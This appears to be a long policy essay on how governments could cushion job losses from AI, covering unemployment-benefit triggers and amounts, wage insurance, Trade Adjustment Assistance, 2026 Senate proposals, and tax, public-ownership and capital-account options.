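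The cause of job losses matters later, when the government decides how long support should last. A recession usually ends, but employers that have replaced staff with AI may never hire them back. Anthropic recommends creating a small government unit to track AI sector by sector and running new surveys of how much people use it. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* also calls for frequent data on AI use and better tracking of people who change jobs. If employment stays low in the occupations where companies use AI most but recovers in others, that is some evidence that the losses will last.

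### When job losses outrun the statistics

Suppose unemployment starts at 4 percent and rises by a full percentage point every month. It passes 6.5 percent in the third month, but its three-month average doesn't until the fourth. The government publishes the fourth month's figure in the fifth, when unemployment is about 9 percent.

Weekly benefit claims are faster. Minnesota's claims rule started its extension on 3 May 2020, less than two months after the pandemic shutdowns began. Claims are a good way to start a programme quickly, but events later that year showed that they are a poor way to end one.

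Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if AI advanced very rapidly. For that case, they recommend tracking several indicators in real time, including the length of tasks that AI can complete alone. They suggest that governments revise their assumptions if, for example, AI can carry out software projects lasting several weeks. Economists disagree so much about what a given level of AI would do to jobs that such a milestone is a weak reason to start paying benefits, but it is a better reason to take inexpensive steps, such as training more claims staff or testing whether the payment system can handle a surge.

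A law could also let a labour minister start payments before the statistics confirm the need. The payments would end automatically after 13 weeks unless the statistics had reached the threshold by then. A minister might misuse this power before an election, but the time limit would keep the cost fairly small.

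## Preparing unemployment benefits and wage insurance

Even if an automatic trigger starts extra benefits on time, a displaced worker can be left almost unprotected if those benefits are small. In the United States, unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's former wage for a limited time after a layoff. Each state sets its own amounts and time limits, so people who lose identical jobs in different states can receive very different sums.

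### What a displaced worker gets in Florida

Florida pays at most $275 a week for at most 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. The worker in the earlier example earned $60,000 a year, or about $1,154 a week. In Florida they would receive 24 percent of their weekly pay for 12 weeks, then nothing for the other 27 weeks of a nine-month search. These benefits total $3,300, about 3 percent of the $105,000 the worker loses when five years of lower pay are included.

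Florida's formula pays about half of someone's former wage, but the cap takes effect once pay reaches about $28,600 a year. If the state removed the cap and kept the 12-week limit, the worker would get about $6,900. If it kept the cap and paid for 26 weeks, the limit in most states, they would get $7,150. Making both changes would bring the total to $15,000, a third of the wages lost during the search. The worker would still get no help with the $60,000 they lose by earning less afterwards, because benefits stop when they start a full-time job.

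Many other people would get nothing. Most recent graduates can't claim because they haven't worked long enough, which is a serious gap if AI mainly affects the hiring of young people. Many freelancers and gig workers neither pay into the system nor receive benefits, as AI Frontiers notes. Others qualify but have trouble applying. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that enrolment depends partly on people's ability to handle the paperwork.

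### What longer and larger benefits do

Benefits are meant to let people keep paying for food and rent while they look for work. Using bank records, *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel, 2019) finds that people's spending fell by about 12 percent when their benefits ran out, even though they could have seen the date coming for months. The paper estimates that the gain from steadier spending is about four times as large when a government lengthens benefits as when it raises them. That estimate may not apply to a state that pays as little as Florida.

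Extending benefits also lengthens job searches. In a 1990 study, Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer found that each additional week of benefits kept recipients unemployed 0.16 to 0.20 weeks longer on average. At that rate, thirteen extra weeks of benefits would add 2.1 to 2.6 weeks of unemployment, or about $1,900 to $2,400 in lost wages for someone whose next job pays $48,000 a year.

Unemployment benefits lengthen the time people spend out of work, and some of that extra time is useful. Raj Chetty estimated in 2008 that about 60 percent of this effect comes from people being able to afford a longer search. Someone who would otherwise have to accept the first offer to pay the rent can wait for one that uses their skills. The rest of the effect comes from a weaker incentive to take a job.

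During the pandemic, Congress temporarily added $600 a week to every unemployment payment. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2024), Ganong and colleagues found that recipients spent much of the extra money and, surprisingly, took only slightly longer to find work. But jobs were scarce and people knew the supplement was temporary. A permanent increase in a strong economy could discourage work more, as Sweden's generous coverage seems to have done.

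The evidence supports moderate benefits in ordinary times and longer-lasting ones when unemployment is high, since even the long extensions after the financial crisis raised unemployment only slightly.

### How the payment systems failed in 2020

Congress chose a flat $600 because many states' old computers couldn't have quickly calculated a fixed percentage of each worker's former wage. A cleaner who had earned $400 a week might get $200 from the state and $600 from the supplement, or twice their former pay. The worker on $60,000 would have received $875 in Florida, or 76 percent of their former pay. Ganong, Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated in 2020 that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more from benefits than they had earned.

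At the peak of the pandemic layoffs in 2020, more than six million Americans applied for unemployment benefits in a single week, almost nine times the previous record. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, the 1959 programming language the state's system still used. Florida had spent $77 million on a newer online system, but it crashed so often that the state handed out paper forms. New software therefore has to be designed to handle a surge in claims.

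A brief surge in claims can delay payments long after it ends. Suppose an office can process 10,000 claims a week and normally receives 8,000. If 50,000 people apply every week for six weeks, the backlog reaches 240,000. Once applications return to normal, the office can reduce the backlog by only 2,000 a week, so clearing it takes more than two years. Even if the office then doubles its capacity, it needs 20 weeks. Someone with $400 in the bank can't wait that long, even if the state eventually pays everything it owes.

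Fraud was also far worse than usual. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. A new programme for self-employed people was especially vulnerable because applicants could at first report their own earnings without proof, and they had no employer who could contradict them.

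Stricter checks would have stopped some of this but delayed honest applicants. Suppose 100,000 of a million claims are fraudulent, and an identity check stops 90 percent of those while wrongly holding up 5 percent of the honest ones. The state avoids paying 90,000 fraudulent claims but delays 45,000 honest ones. A sensible compromise is to pay most claims at once and have staff review the suspicious ones by a set deadline. That only works if the state has hired and trained the staff beforehand.

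Better records would reduce delay and fraud. States usually receive wage data from employers once a quarter, so an unemployment office may not know what someone earned last month. More frequent reports would let the office pay a percentage of recent wages automatically. For self-employed people, it could start from the income on their last tax return and correct the amount later. New graduates have no earnings to check, so a flat payment after an identity check is probably the simplest option.

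These repairs are easy to postpone. Martha Gimbel points out in The Argument that headlines about people waiting months for unemployment benefits have stopped only because fewer people now rely on the system.

### How wage insurance works

Unemployment benefits end when a worker accepts a job, even if it pays far less than the old one. Wage insurance begins at that point and temporarily covers part of the gap:

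yearly payment = share covered × (old pay − new pay), up to a limit

The United States has tried wage insurance within the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme. In its later form, the scheme covered half the gap between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Workers had to be at least 50, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. If the worker in the example is old enough, they would receive $6,000 a year, half the gap between $60,000 and $48,000, and reach the limit after 20 months. The payments would replace only a sixth of what they lose over five years from the lower wage.

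Wage insurance could still affect how soon someone goes back to work. Suppose they can start a $48,000 job now or wait three months for one that pays $54,000. Over the next two years, the first job would bring in $96,000 and the second $94,500. Wage insurance would raise the total for the first job to $106,000 but add nothing for the second, which pays too much to qualify.

Taking the first job would leave the worker $6,500 worse off after five years, with $250,000 in wages and insurance compared with $256,500 if they had waited. The strict salary limit causes much of the problem, and a government could replace it with a payment that falls gradually as the new wage rises.

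Employers might also capture some of the money by offering lower wages. Suppose the government covers half of a worker's lost pay. A worker whose old job paid $60,000 and whose new one pays $48,000 then receives $54,000 a year while the insurance lasts. If the employer offers $46,000 instead, the worker still receives $53,000. Competition for staff limits this when jobs are plentiful, but the danger would be greater if demand for human work fell and many people with wage insurance competed for the same vacancies.

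### What trials of wage insurance found

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, provides the most encouraging evidence. It uses the American scheme's minimum age of 50 to compare workers who were just too young to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were just old enough. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at that age is probably an effect of the insurance.

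Equitable Growth reports that workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job over the first two years. That advantage then disappeared, but their total earnings over four years were $18,000 higher, mainly because they spent less time out of work rather than because they found better-paid jobs. The researchers estimated that the insurance brought the government more revenue than it cost.

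Whether wage insurance would pay for itself elsewhere depends partly on the unemployment benefits it replaces. Suppose the insurance costs $10,000 and gets the worker into the $48,000 job three months earlier. At a tax rate of 20 percent, the government collects $2,400 on the extra $12,000 in wages. If the worker would otherwise have received $865 a week in unemployment benefits, the government also saves about $11,200. In Florida, where benefits last only 12 weeks, shortening a worker's search from nine months to six wouldn't reduce what the state pays in benefits.

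The study covers people aged about 50 who lost jobs because of foreign trade, many of whom had worked in factories. A 30-year-old office worker might respond differently. Comparing people just above and below the age limit also can't show how many of the jobs would otherwise have gone to someone slightly younger.

A Canadian experiment in the 1990s was less successful, although it offered more money. The Earnings Supplement Project randomly chose displaced workers in five cities and offered them 75 percent of the gap for two years, up to $250 a week, if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The worker in the example would have received $9,000 a year. The offer raised the share who found full-time work by the deadline by only about four percentage points and hardly reduced spending on unemployment benefits. About four in five of those offered the supplement never received a payment,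 because they either found no full-time job in time or found one that paid as much as their old job.

In 2003, Germany introduced a similar subsidy for unemployed people over 50. Few people used it, and evaluations found no clear effect on how many returned to work.

Wage insurance therefore looks worth preparing for older workers, whose pay often falls sharply after a layoff. The evidence for extending it to everyone is weaker. It is best suited to faster job turnover, when laid-off workers can find new jobs but at lower pay, and it doesn't help people who can't find work.

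### Whether the cause of job loss should matter

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, when the government wanted to lower tariffs and expected some workers to lose their jobs to imports. Together with unemployment insurance, the program could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's former wage for a year, plus another 26 weeks for workers in training. To qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss.

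The test was so strict that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in roughly the first six years, according to Equitable Growth's history of the programme. The first approvals came in November 1969.

In 1974 Congress made the test easier and gave officials 60 days to decide. They approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate reached 81 percent in 1980, but fell below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line.

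Service workers couldn't qualify until 2009. A similar oversight today could exclude the next occupation AI affects. The number of approved workers rose to about 280,000 in 2010, but later extensions became tied to disputes over trade policy. The programme lapsed in 2022 and now helps only workers approved before then.

The programme was also far too small for the China shock, which eliminated up to two million jobs. From 2004 to 2006, it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training.

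Researchers disagree about how much it helped participants. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that after four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed people in employment and earnings, but hadn't made up the income they lost while training. The estimated net cost to society was $53,802 per participant. Hyman's ten-year study of training had more favourable results. The Mathematica evaluation probably ended too soon, and it covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work.

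Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that government safety nets have failed in the past and could leave millions of people idle. The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance is evidence that a government can run such a programme badly, but it is weaker evidence against benefits in general, because many displaced workers never received any help from the programme.

Linking aid to a specific cause of job loss may have political benefits. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties where more applications for aid had succeeded were less likely to ask for protection from imports. A programme for people displaced by AI might reduce opposition to the technology. But Yotam Margalit found that where officials had refused a larger share of applicants, voters turned more strongly against the president's party over jobs lost to foreign competition. A government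 that promises special help and then refuses most applicants may therefore be worse off politically than if it had promised nothing.

Limiting help to people who lost their jobs because of AI also saves money, so the government can offer each person more. However, officials will make many mistakes. Suppose AI caused 400 of 1,000 layoffs, and officials judge the cause correctly 80 percent of the time. They approve 320 of the 400 people laid off because of AI and refuse the other 80. They also approve 120 of the 600 people who lost their jobs for another reason. More than a quarter of the money goes to people the programme wasn't meant for, and every applicant has to wait for a decision.

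Even a perfect test could give generous support to a well-paid analyst replaced by AI and much less to a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt. Equitable Growth therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, with targeted help only as a supplement. President Nixon made a similar proposal in 1973, to replace Trade Adjustment Assistance with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also aims to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason".

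The case for ignoring the cause of a job loss is convincing, especially for benefits that people need within weeks. A government that wants to do more for workers with the largest losses can base the extra help on facts it can check, such as how long they held the old job and how much less the new one pays. Wage insurance, for example, bases payments on the gap in pay, regardless of why the old job disappeared.

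### The proposals of 2026

Gimbel argues for repairing unemployment insurance before creating new programs, because it already exists in all 50 states and covers workers in many industries, whereas a universal basic income would need a huge budget and new infrastructure. Gimbel also notes that industrial robots reduced employment between 1990 and 2007 without causing mass unemployment, because displaced workers, on average, found other jobs.

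This is a good argument if AI causes temporary or scattered job losses. Gimbel acknowledges that the system has gaps but doesn't say how to fill them or what that would cost. Repairing the system's computers would not help graduates who aren't eligible for benefits.

Under Hertel-Fernandez's plan, workers could choose to get their unemployment benefits through a certified union-run fund, and the state would give the fund enough money to cover those benefits. The funds could also offer training and help finding a job, and charge extra for additional services. Union staff who know an industry might persuade more eligible people to claim benefits.

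Adding funds wouldn't by itself raise a $275 benefit or cover a graduate, and Hertel-Fernandez wants wider reforms of the system at the same time. Every fund would also need enough staff, computers and fraud checks to handle a surge in claims. In a poll by the centre that published the plan, at least half of voters supported the plan after hearing arguments on both sides.

In 2015 the economist Robert Litan argued that many laid-off workers would never regain their old jobs or pay, and that wage insurance would return them to work quickly while reducing the loss. Brookings (2015) quoted him as calling wage insurance "targeted and inexpensive". His October 2026 plan for transition insurance specifically targets disruption from AI.

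The cost of wage insurance depends on how many people need it. Paying a million workers the old maximum of $10,000 each would cost $10 billion over about two years. Paying ten million workers that amount would cost $100 billion.

Senator Ron Wyden's draft bill is the most detailed of the four proposals. He published it in October 2026 with three other Democrats, including Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would set federal minimum standards for benefits, extend them in downturns and create an allowance for jobseekers the system leaves out, such as gig workers. It would also pay "Transition Wages" to people displaced by AI while they retrain.

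The bill builds on one from 2025, and the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), from Senator Bennet's office, gives the earlier bill's amounts. States would have to pay 75 percent of former earnings for at least 26 weeks. They could cap the benefit at two-thirds of the state's average wage or higher. If that average was $1,300 a week, the cap would be at least $867, just above the $865 that the worker in the example would get.

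The next table applies those amounts to the example worker, then adds the wage insurance from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which is not part of Wyden's bill.

| | Paid to the worker | Share of the $105,000 loss | Cost for a million such workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's current rules | $3,300 | 3% | $3.3 billion |
| 75% of pay for 26 weeks | $22,500 | 21% | $22.5 billion |
| The same for 39 weeks, once unemployment reaches 5.5% | $33,750 | 32% | $33.8 billion |
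| 39 weeks, then wage insurance | $43,750 | 42% | $43.8 billion |

Even the last combination leaves the worker with more than $61,000 of the loss, mostly from lower pay in later years. The worker would still need savings to get through the job search, but far less. The costs in the table assume that nobody stays unemployed longer because of the higher benefit.

The 2025 bill would have given new entrants and self-employed people $250 a week, normally for 26 weeks. A graduate looking for a first job could have received $6,500, almost twice what Florida now pays the example worker. This allowance would fill the largest gap in coverage. But many claimants would have no recent employer to confirm their claims, so states would need the identity and income checks they lacked in 2020.

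Under Wyden's bill, benefits would last longest when unemployment was highest. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that the bill would double their duration to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, and Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026) puts the threshold at 8.5 percent. The 2025 version added 52 weeks to the regular 26 at that threshold. It also removed the comparison with past years and counted people on extensions, which would have fixed two of the faults that ended Extended Benefits too early.

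The cost depends mainly on how many unemployed people receive money and how much each gets. At 8.5 percent unemployment, about 14.5 million Americans would be out of work. If 28 percent of them received $359 a week, as in 2018, the government would spend $76 billion a year. If half of them received $600 a week and another three million people got the $250 allowance, it would spend about $265 billion. Much of the difference would go to people who get nothing now.

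Transition Wages could make retraining much less risky. Blake reports that workers could receive up to 26 additional weeks of support. At $865 a week, the full 26 weeks would come to about $22,500, almost half of the $48,000 in pay that the worker in the earlier example gives up to take a year's course. That worker would then break even after a little over two years in the new occupation instead of four. But reserving this money for people displaced by AI repeats the mistake of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Congress could avoid this by opening the payments to any long-serving worker who loses a job and enrols in an approved course.

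Wyden proposes to help pay for all this by taxing data centre operators and ending some of their tax breaks. The announcement includes no estimate of what the benefits would cost or how much the tax would raise. Blake reported before the November elections that the bill was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would give states until January 2028 to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, someone laid off in Florida that summer could still be limited to 12 weeks.

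## Preparing for a lasting fall in demand for labour

Unemployment benefits, wage insurance and retraining help people get from one job to the next, so they fail if there are no jobs to move to. At 8.5 percent unemployment, the 2025 Senate bill would have paid benefits for up to 78 weeks, or about $67,500 for the worker who earned $60,000. If that worker was 20 years from retirement and never found another job, the benefits would replace less than 6 percent of the $1.2 million in lost pay.

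A government could keep extending the benefits, but paying people in proportion to their old wages gets harder to justify as the years pass. At 75 percent of former pay, the worker would receive $45,000 a year and a cleaner who had earned $20,000 would receive $15,000, even if neither had worked for a decade. Anthropic therefore suggests that payments move towards a common floor as extensions lengthen. A floor can also be much cheaper. In the "Capital wins" scenario, about 14 million fewer Americans would have work. Paying that many people $45,000 a year each would cost $630 billion, while a floor of $15,000 would cost $210 billion.

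### Why revenue weakens as costs rise

American taxes generally take a larger share of wages than of income from capital. Suppose AI replaces a worker who earns $60,000 a year, and the company's owners keep the whole saving. The government collected about $12,400 from the worker's pay at 20.6 percent, the average federal tax rate for all households. It collects $9,000 from the owners at the 15 percent that Dynan and colleagues assume for capital income from AI. If it also pays the worker $15,000 a year, it is about $18,400 a year worse off. Replacing a low-paid worker may not reduce revenue, because some already pay less than 15 percent, but they still need support.

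Higher taxes on wages can't make up for this indefinitely. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that such a tax could raise:

largest wage tax revenue ÷ national output = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the capital share and ε measures how much less people work when a tax cuts their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when the capital share is 40 percent, but only 18 percent when the capital share is 80 percent. American governments together collect about 25 percent of output in tax. If labour's share fell below about 29 percent, a tax on wages alone could not raise that much. These limits are theoretical, since reaching them would take tax rates of 77 percent or more.

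A smaller share of a much larger economy could still be more money. If output doubled, 18 percent of it would exceed 25 percent of today's output. Whether that was enough would depend on how many people needed support.

### Federal debt when the gains go to capital

The Congressional Budget Office expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years. Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would reach only 126 percent if AI makes the economy 35 percent larger and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth. If people in the top fifth receive the gains partly as wages, debt would fall to 81 percent, below today's level.

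The difference comes from tax rates. When wages share in the gains, Dynan and colleagues apply 25.9 percent, the average federal rate for the top fifth. For capital income alone, they work out a lower rate in four steps:

- New investments that earn just enough to be worth making face a tax rate of about 10 percent, a rough average of 6 percent for equipment and 21 percent for buildings.
- Income from existing assets and unusually high profits faces 28 percent. The company pays 21 percent, and its owners pay about 9 percent of what remains (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). The owners' rate is low because they pay only when they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on gains from before the inheritance.
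- If half the income comes from each source, the average is 19 percent.
- An allowance for tax evasion brings it down to 15 percent.

A rough calculation shows how this becomes a large gap in debt. After 30 years, AI adds 35 to every 100 of output. A 25.9 percent tax on that 35 raises 9.1, while a 15 percent tax raises 5.3. The difference is 3.8, or 2.8 percent of the larger economy of 135. A shortfall that grows steadily from zero to 2.8 percent of GDP adds up to about 42 percent over 30 years, close to the 45-point gap between the two estimates.

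The even split between the two sources of income is a guess. If three-quarters came from existing assets and unusually high profits, which seems possible if a few companies dominate AI, the final rate would be nearly 19 percent. That would close about a third of the gap.

The improvement in the debt is fragile too. In "Rising tide", debt ends up 39 points lower, but 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, the pensions of people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. If Congress let spending keep pace with GDP, as it has for many programmes, much of the improvement would disappear. The estimates also leave out any new help for displaced workers.

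### Six responses compared

The costs in this table are for the United States. The entries on speed and reversibility are rough judgements.

| Response | Cost or revenue | How soon it could help | How easily a government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income of $15,000 for everyone | Over $5 trillion a year | Within months, if the payment system is ready | With difficulty, because everyone would lose a payment |
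| Public jobs for 14 million people at $75,000 each | About $1 trillion a year | After several years of organising the work | Gradually, as private employers hire again |
| Consumption tax | A rate of 37.5 percent could replace all current taxes | After a few years, since there is no national sales tax | Easily, by cutting the rate |
| Higher taxes on capital | Depends on the rate and how much capital leaves | Within a year or two, through existing taxes | Easily, so owners have reason to lobby for it |
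| Public wealth fund | $7 trillion in shares, in the largest current proposal | Slowly, unless it takes over existing shares | With difficulty, because it would have to sell its shares |
| Capital accounts with $10,000 for each adult | $2.7 trillion, once | After decades of growth | Hardly at all, because people own the money |

A tax that is easy to repeal is useful if the job losses turn out to be temporary, but vulnerable if they last, because owners of capital may gain enough political power to repeal it.

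### Paying everyone or paying people to work

A basic income of $15,000 a year would be slightly below the poverty line for a single person. Yet it would cost nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. If 14 million people lost their jobs, they would make up only about 4 percent of the recipients.

The net amount redistributed would be smaller than the total cost, because the government would take much of the money back in tax. Suppose it paid everyone $15,000 and added a 25 percent tax to everything they bought. Someone who bought $30,000 of goods would pay $7,500 in tax and end up $7,500 ahead. Someone who bought $60,000 of goods would break even, and someone who bought $200,000 would lose $35,000. The government could also save money by ending existing benefits. But Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, found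 that this would shift support towards middle-income households and adults without children or disabilities.

The case for paying everyone becomes stronger as job losses spread. Supporting only those out of work costs far less than paying everyone when they are few, but once most people lack work, checking who can't find a job and who isn't looking achieves little.

Money doesn't replace everything people get from a job. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans in which 67 percent thought a future without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. To provide income in such a future, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent chose a monthly payment to every adult. An experiment in a refugee camp gives stronger evidence because some participants actually worked. Employment improved their wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those employed were willing to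 keep working for a while without pay.

Some of the harm of joblessness may depend on social expectations. Long-term unemployed Germans become much more satisfied with their lives when they retire, although they still have no job. Joblessness might therefore hurt less if it became normal.

Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and counselling. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, he calculates that 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year, compared with $3 trillion or more for basic income plans. A public job costs five times as much as a $15,000 payment, but somebody benefits from the work, and the government recovers part of the cost in tax.

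The United States has created public jobs on a similar scale before. Unemployment stayed above 14 percent from 1931 to 1940, and the Works Progress Administration employed about 3 million people, or 6 percent of a labour force of about 50 million. Fourteen million people would be about 8 percent of today's labour force of roughly 170 million. Many of the programme's jobs were in construction, which now requires more skill and machinery. Dynan and colleagues think personal care would suit a large programme better, because it needs little equipment and many older people will want more care than they can afford.

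However, not every displaced accountant would make a good carer. Sperling reports that about 40 percent of the staff who support people with developmental disabilities leave within a year, partly because of low pay. Higher wages would keep more of them, but might also draw carers out of private jobs that already meet the same need. A government could test this with a small programme now, since there are already too few carers.

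### Taxing consumption before capital

A government needs a tax base that doesn't shrink with wages, whichever form of support it chooses. Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption before capital, because a tax on the returns from saving encourages people to spend their money sooner. For example, $1,000 invested at 5 percent a year after inflation grows to $4,322 in 30 years. A 30 percent tax on each year's return reduces that to $2,807, or 35 percent less, but someone who spends the $1,000 today pays none of it. A 37.5 percent consumption tax cuts what both the investor and the spender can buy by 27 percent, so it doesn't favour spending over investing.

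Korinek and Lockwood get the 37.5 percent by dividing total tax revenue, a quarter of GDP, by consumption, which they put at two-thirds of income. The rate would have to be higher if people avoided the tax, for example by buying unofficially or doing more for themselves at home. The tax would also reduce what people's existing savings could buy. The $45,000 that a worker had put aside for nine months without pay would buy only about $32,700 worth of goods. Introducing the tax suddenly could therefore weaken the best private protection against a short spell without work.

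Several proposals would tax AI's computing power, its output or the robots it runs. Korinek and Lockwood would tax these when consumers buy them, but not when businesses use them to produce something else, because taxing business use would discourage investment. This advice suits AI companies, and Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. But economists gave the same advice about machinery long before AI, and Anthropic had no say in the paper.

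Korinek and Lockwood see taxes on ordinary returns to capital as a useful supplement to a consumption tax if evasion limits what the consumption tax can raise. Capital taxes would become the main source of revenue if a few owners, or AI systems themselves, reinvested almost everything they earned, because a consumption tax would never apply to the reinvested money. In a simple model of this case, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent. A higher tax would give people more now but leave less capital to tax later.

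In theory, governments can tax unusually high profits heavily without discouraging investment, because investors would have put in the money for less. But such profits are hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Suppose ten companies each invest $1 billion in AI. Nine lose everything and one gets back $12 billion. If the government takes half of the winner's $11 billion gain and doesn't compensate the losers, investors as a group recover $6.5 billion of their $10 billion. Investors who expected this wouldn't have put in the money.

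Companies can also move. If a country raises its profit tax from 21 to 30 percent and more than 30 percent of profits leave, it collects less than before. Governments could prevent some of this by raising taxes together, but each would gain by staying out of the agreement and attracting the others' companies.

### Owning the capital instead of taxing it

Public ownership solves part of this problem. Companies move profits to low-tax countries to leave more for their shareholders, and a government that owns shares gets its portion. Ownership is also harder to undo than a tax, which a narrow majority in Congress can cut.

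In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of a bill for a fund that would pay dividends and finance housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The fund would hold half the stock of the major AI companies, a stake worth $7 trillion according to Cameron (*Silicon Valley Socialism*, 2026). President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes (PYMNTS, *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*, 2026), and 69 percent of Americans surveyed supported making AI companies hand over half their stock (Stanciuc, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, 2026).

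Even a fund this large couldn't replace wages. If it paid out 4 percent of its value each year, every adult would get about $1,000, or about $3,100 if the shares tripled. Paying every American $15,000 a year at that rate would require a fund of more than $127 trillion.

Taking the shares would cost the government nothing at first, but investors might put less money into new companies for fear that it would do so again. Buying the shares with borrowed money avoids this but adds financial risk. If the government borrows $1 trillion at 3 percent and the shares return 6 percent on average, it gains about $30 billion a year. If the shares fall by 40 percent, it loses $400 billion and still owes the full $1 trillion. A fund that buys only listed shares would also miss growth in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to an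 estimate that Dynan and colleagues cite.

The most serious objection is political. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the plan would give the government major control over these companies and a reason to keep them from ever failing. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed an unsafe product. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. These are good reasons for the government to hold only small stakes in companies of all kinds and not to vote its shares, although later politicians could change such rules.

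### Accounts that are both private and public

Individual capital accounts would give people shares of their own. Each account would be a private asset that its owner might be able to withdraw or bequeath, but it would depend on public policy, because the government would make the first deposit, decide who gets an account and set the rules for withdrawals. The accounts could give some protection to families who could never have built up a useful shareholding from their wages.

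The federal government already opens accounts for some children at birth. Anthropic proposes extending them to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. Under the proposal, people could withdraw money for retraining or moving house. The accounts might also hold shares in AI companies, so Anthropic's own shares could become part of a public programme. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts can't make up for job losses that come soon.

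The next table shows why. It uses an assumed return of 5 percent a year after inflation and the earlier example of a worker who loses $105,000 through nine months without work and five years of lower pay.

| Years between the deposit and the job loss | Value of a $10,000 deposit | Share of the $105,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,500 | 10% |
| 5 | $12,800 | 12% |
| 20 | $26,500 | 25% |
| 30 | $43,200 | 41% |

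Share prices give another reason to start early. If AI triples the value of a set of shares, $10,000 invested beforehand becomes $30,000, while $10,000 invested afterwards misses the rise. Dynan and colleagues suggest a law under which the government would start buying shares automatically once capital's share of national income passed a set level. But by then, investors would probably have seen the higher profits coming and bid up the price. A contingency plan therefore works much better for taxes and benefits than for share ownership, because a government has to buy the shares before it knows whether people will need them.

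Accounts also spread money thinly. Depositing $10,000 for each of 270 million adults would cost $2.7 trillion. If 14 million people permanently lost their work, the same sum would provide $193,000 each. Equal accounts protect people against a general shift of income from labour to capital, but they are poor insurance against losing a job.

*Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income* (Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger, 2025) proposes concentrating on people who have little capital, including self-employed workers who can't claim ordinary benefits in some countries. Where households already have large savings, it proposes letting them withdraw a portion early, such as a third, but only after the government declares a prolonged unemployment event. Early withdrawals would bring help sooner, but people would have less left for retirement, and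 many might have to sell shares while prices were low.

### Countries that lose jobs but host no AI companies

A country without AI companies can lose wages to AI without getting any of the profits. Suppose its call centres employ 100,000 people at $10,000 each to serve American clients, and the government collects 20 percent of the $1 billion in wages as tax. If the clients switch to AI, the government loses all $200 million and cannot tax either the software company or the clients. If the call centres had served local businesses instead, those businesses might pay $300 million for foreign software and save $700 million. A 20 percent tax on that saving would raise $140 million.

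Countries whose exports depend on cheap labour are especially vulnerable. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that AI may take away poorer countries' advantage in labour-intensive industries, and that no global institution exists to compensate them on a large scale. A consumption tax can cover AI services bought from abroad, but it raises little if residents have lost their incomes.

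Leicht advises such countries to find something AI companies need. They can offer land and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models, or specialise in scarce supplies, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips. They have reason to worry about access, because when Anthropic first released its Claude Mythos model to selected users in April 2026, those users included no company or government outside the United States.

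For workers, Leicht recommends the Danish combination of easy dismissal, generous temporary benefits and retraining, but acknowledges that people who lose out permanently would need more. Shares in foreign companies could help pay for that. A country of 10 million people that bought $10 billion of foreign shares would have $3,000 per person if the shares tripled in value. But it would have to buy them before the boom, at the market price, and the poorest countries have the least money to do so.

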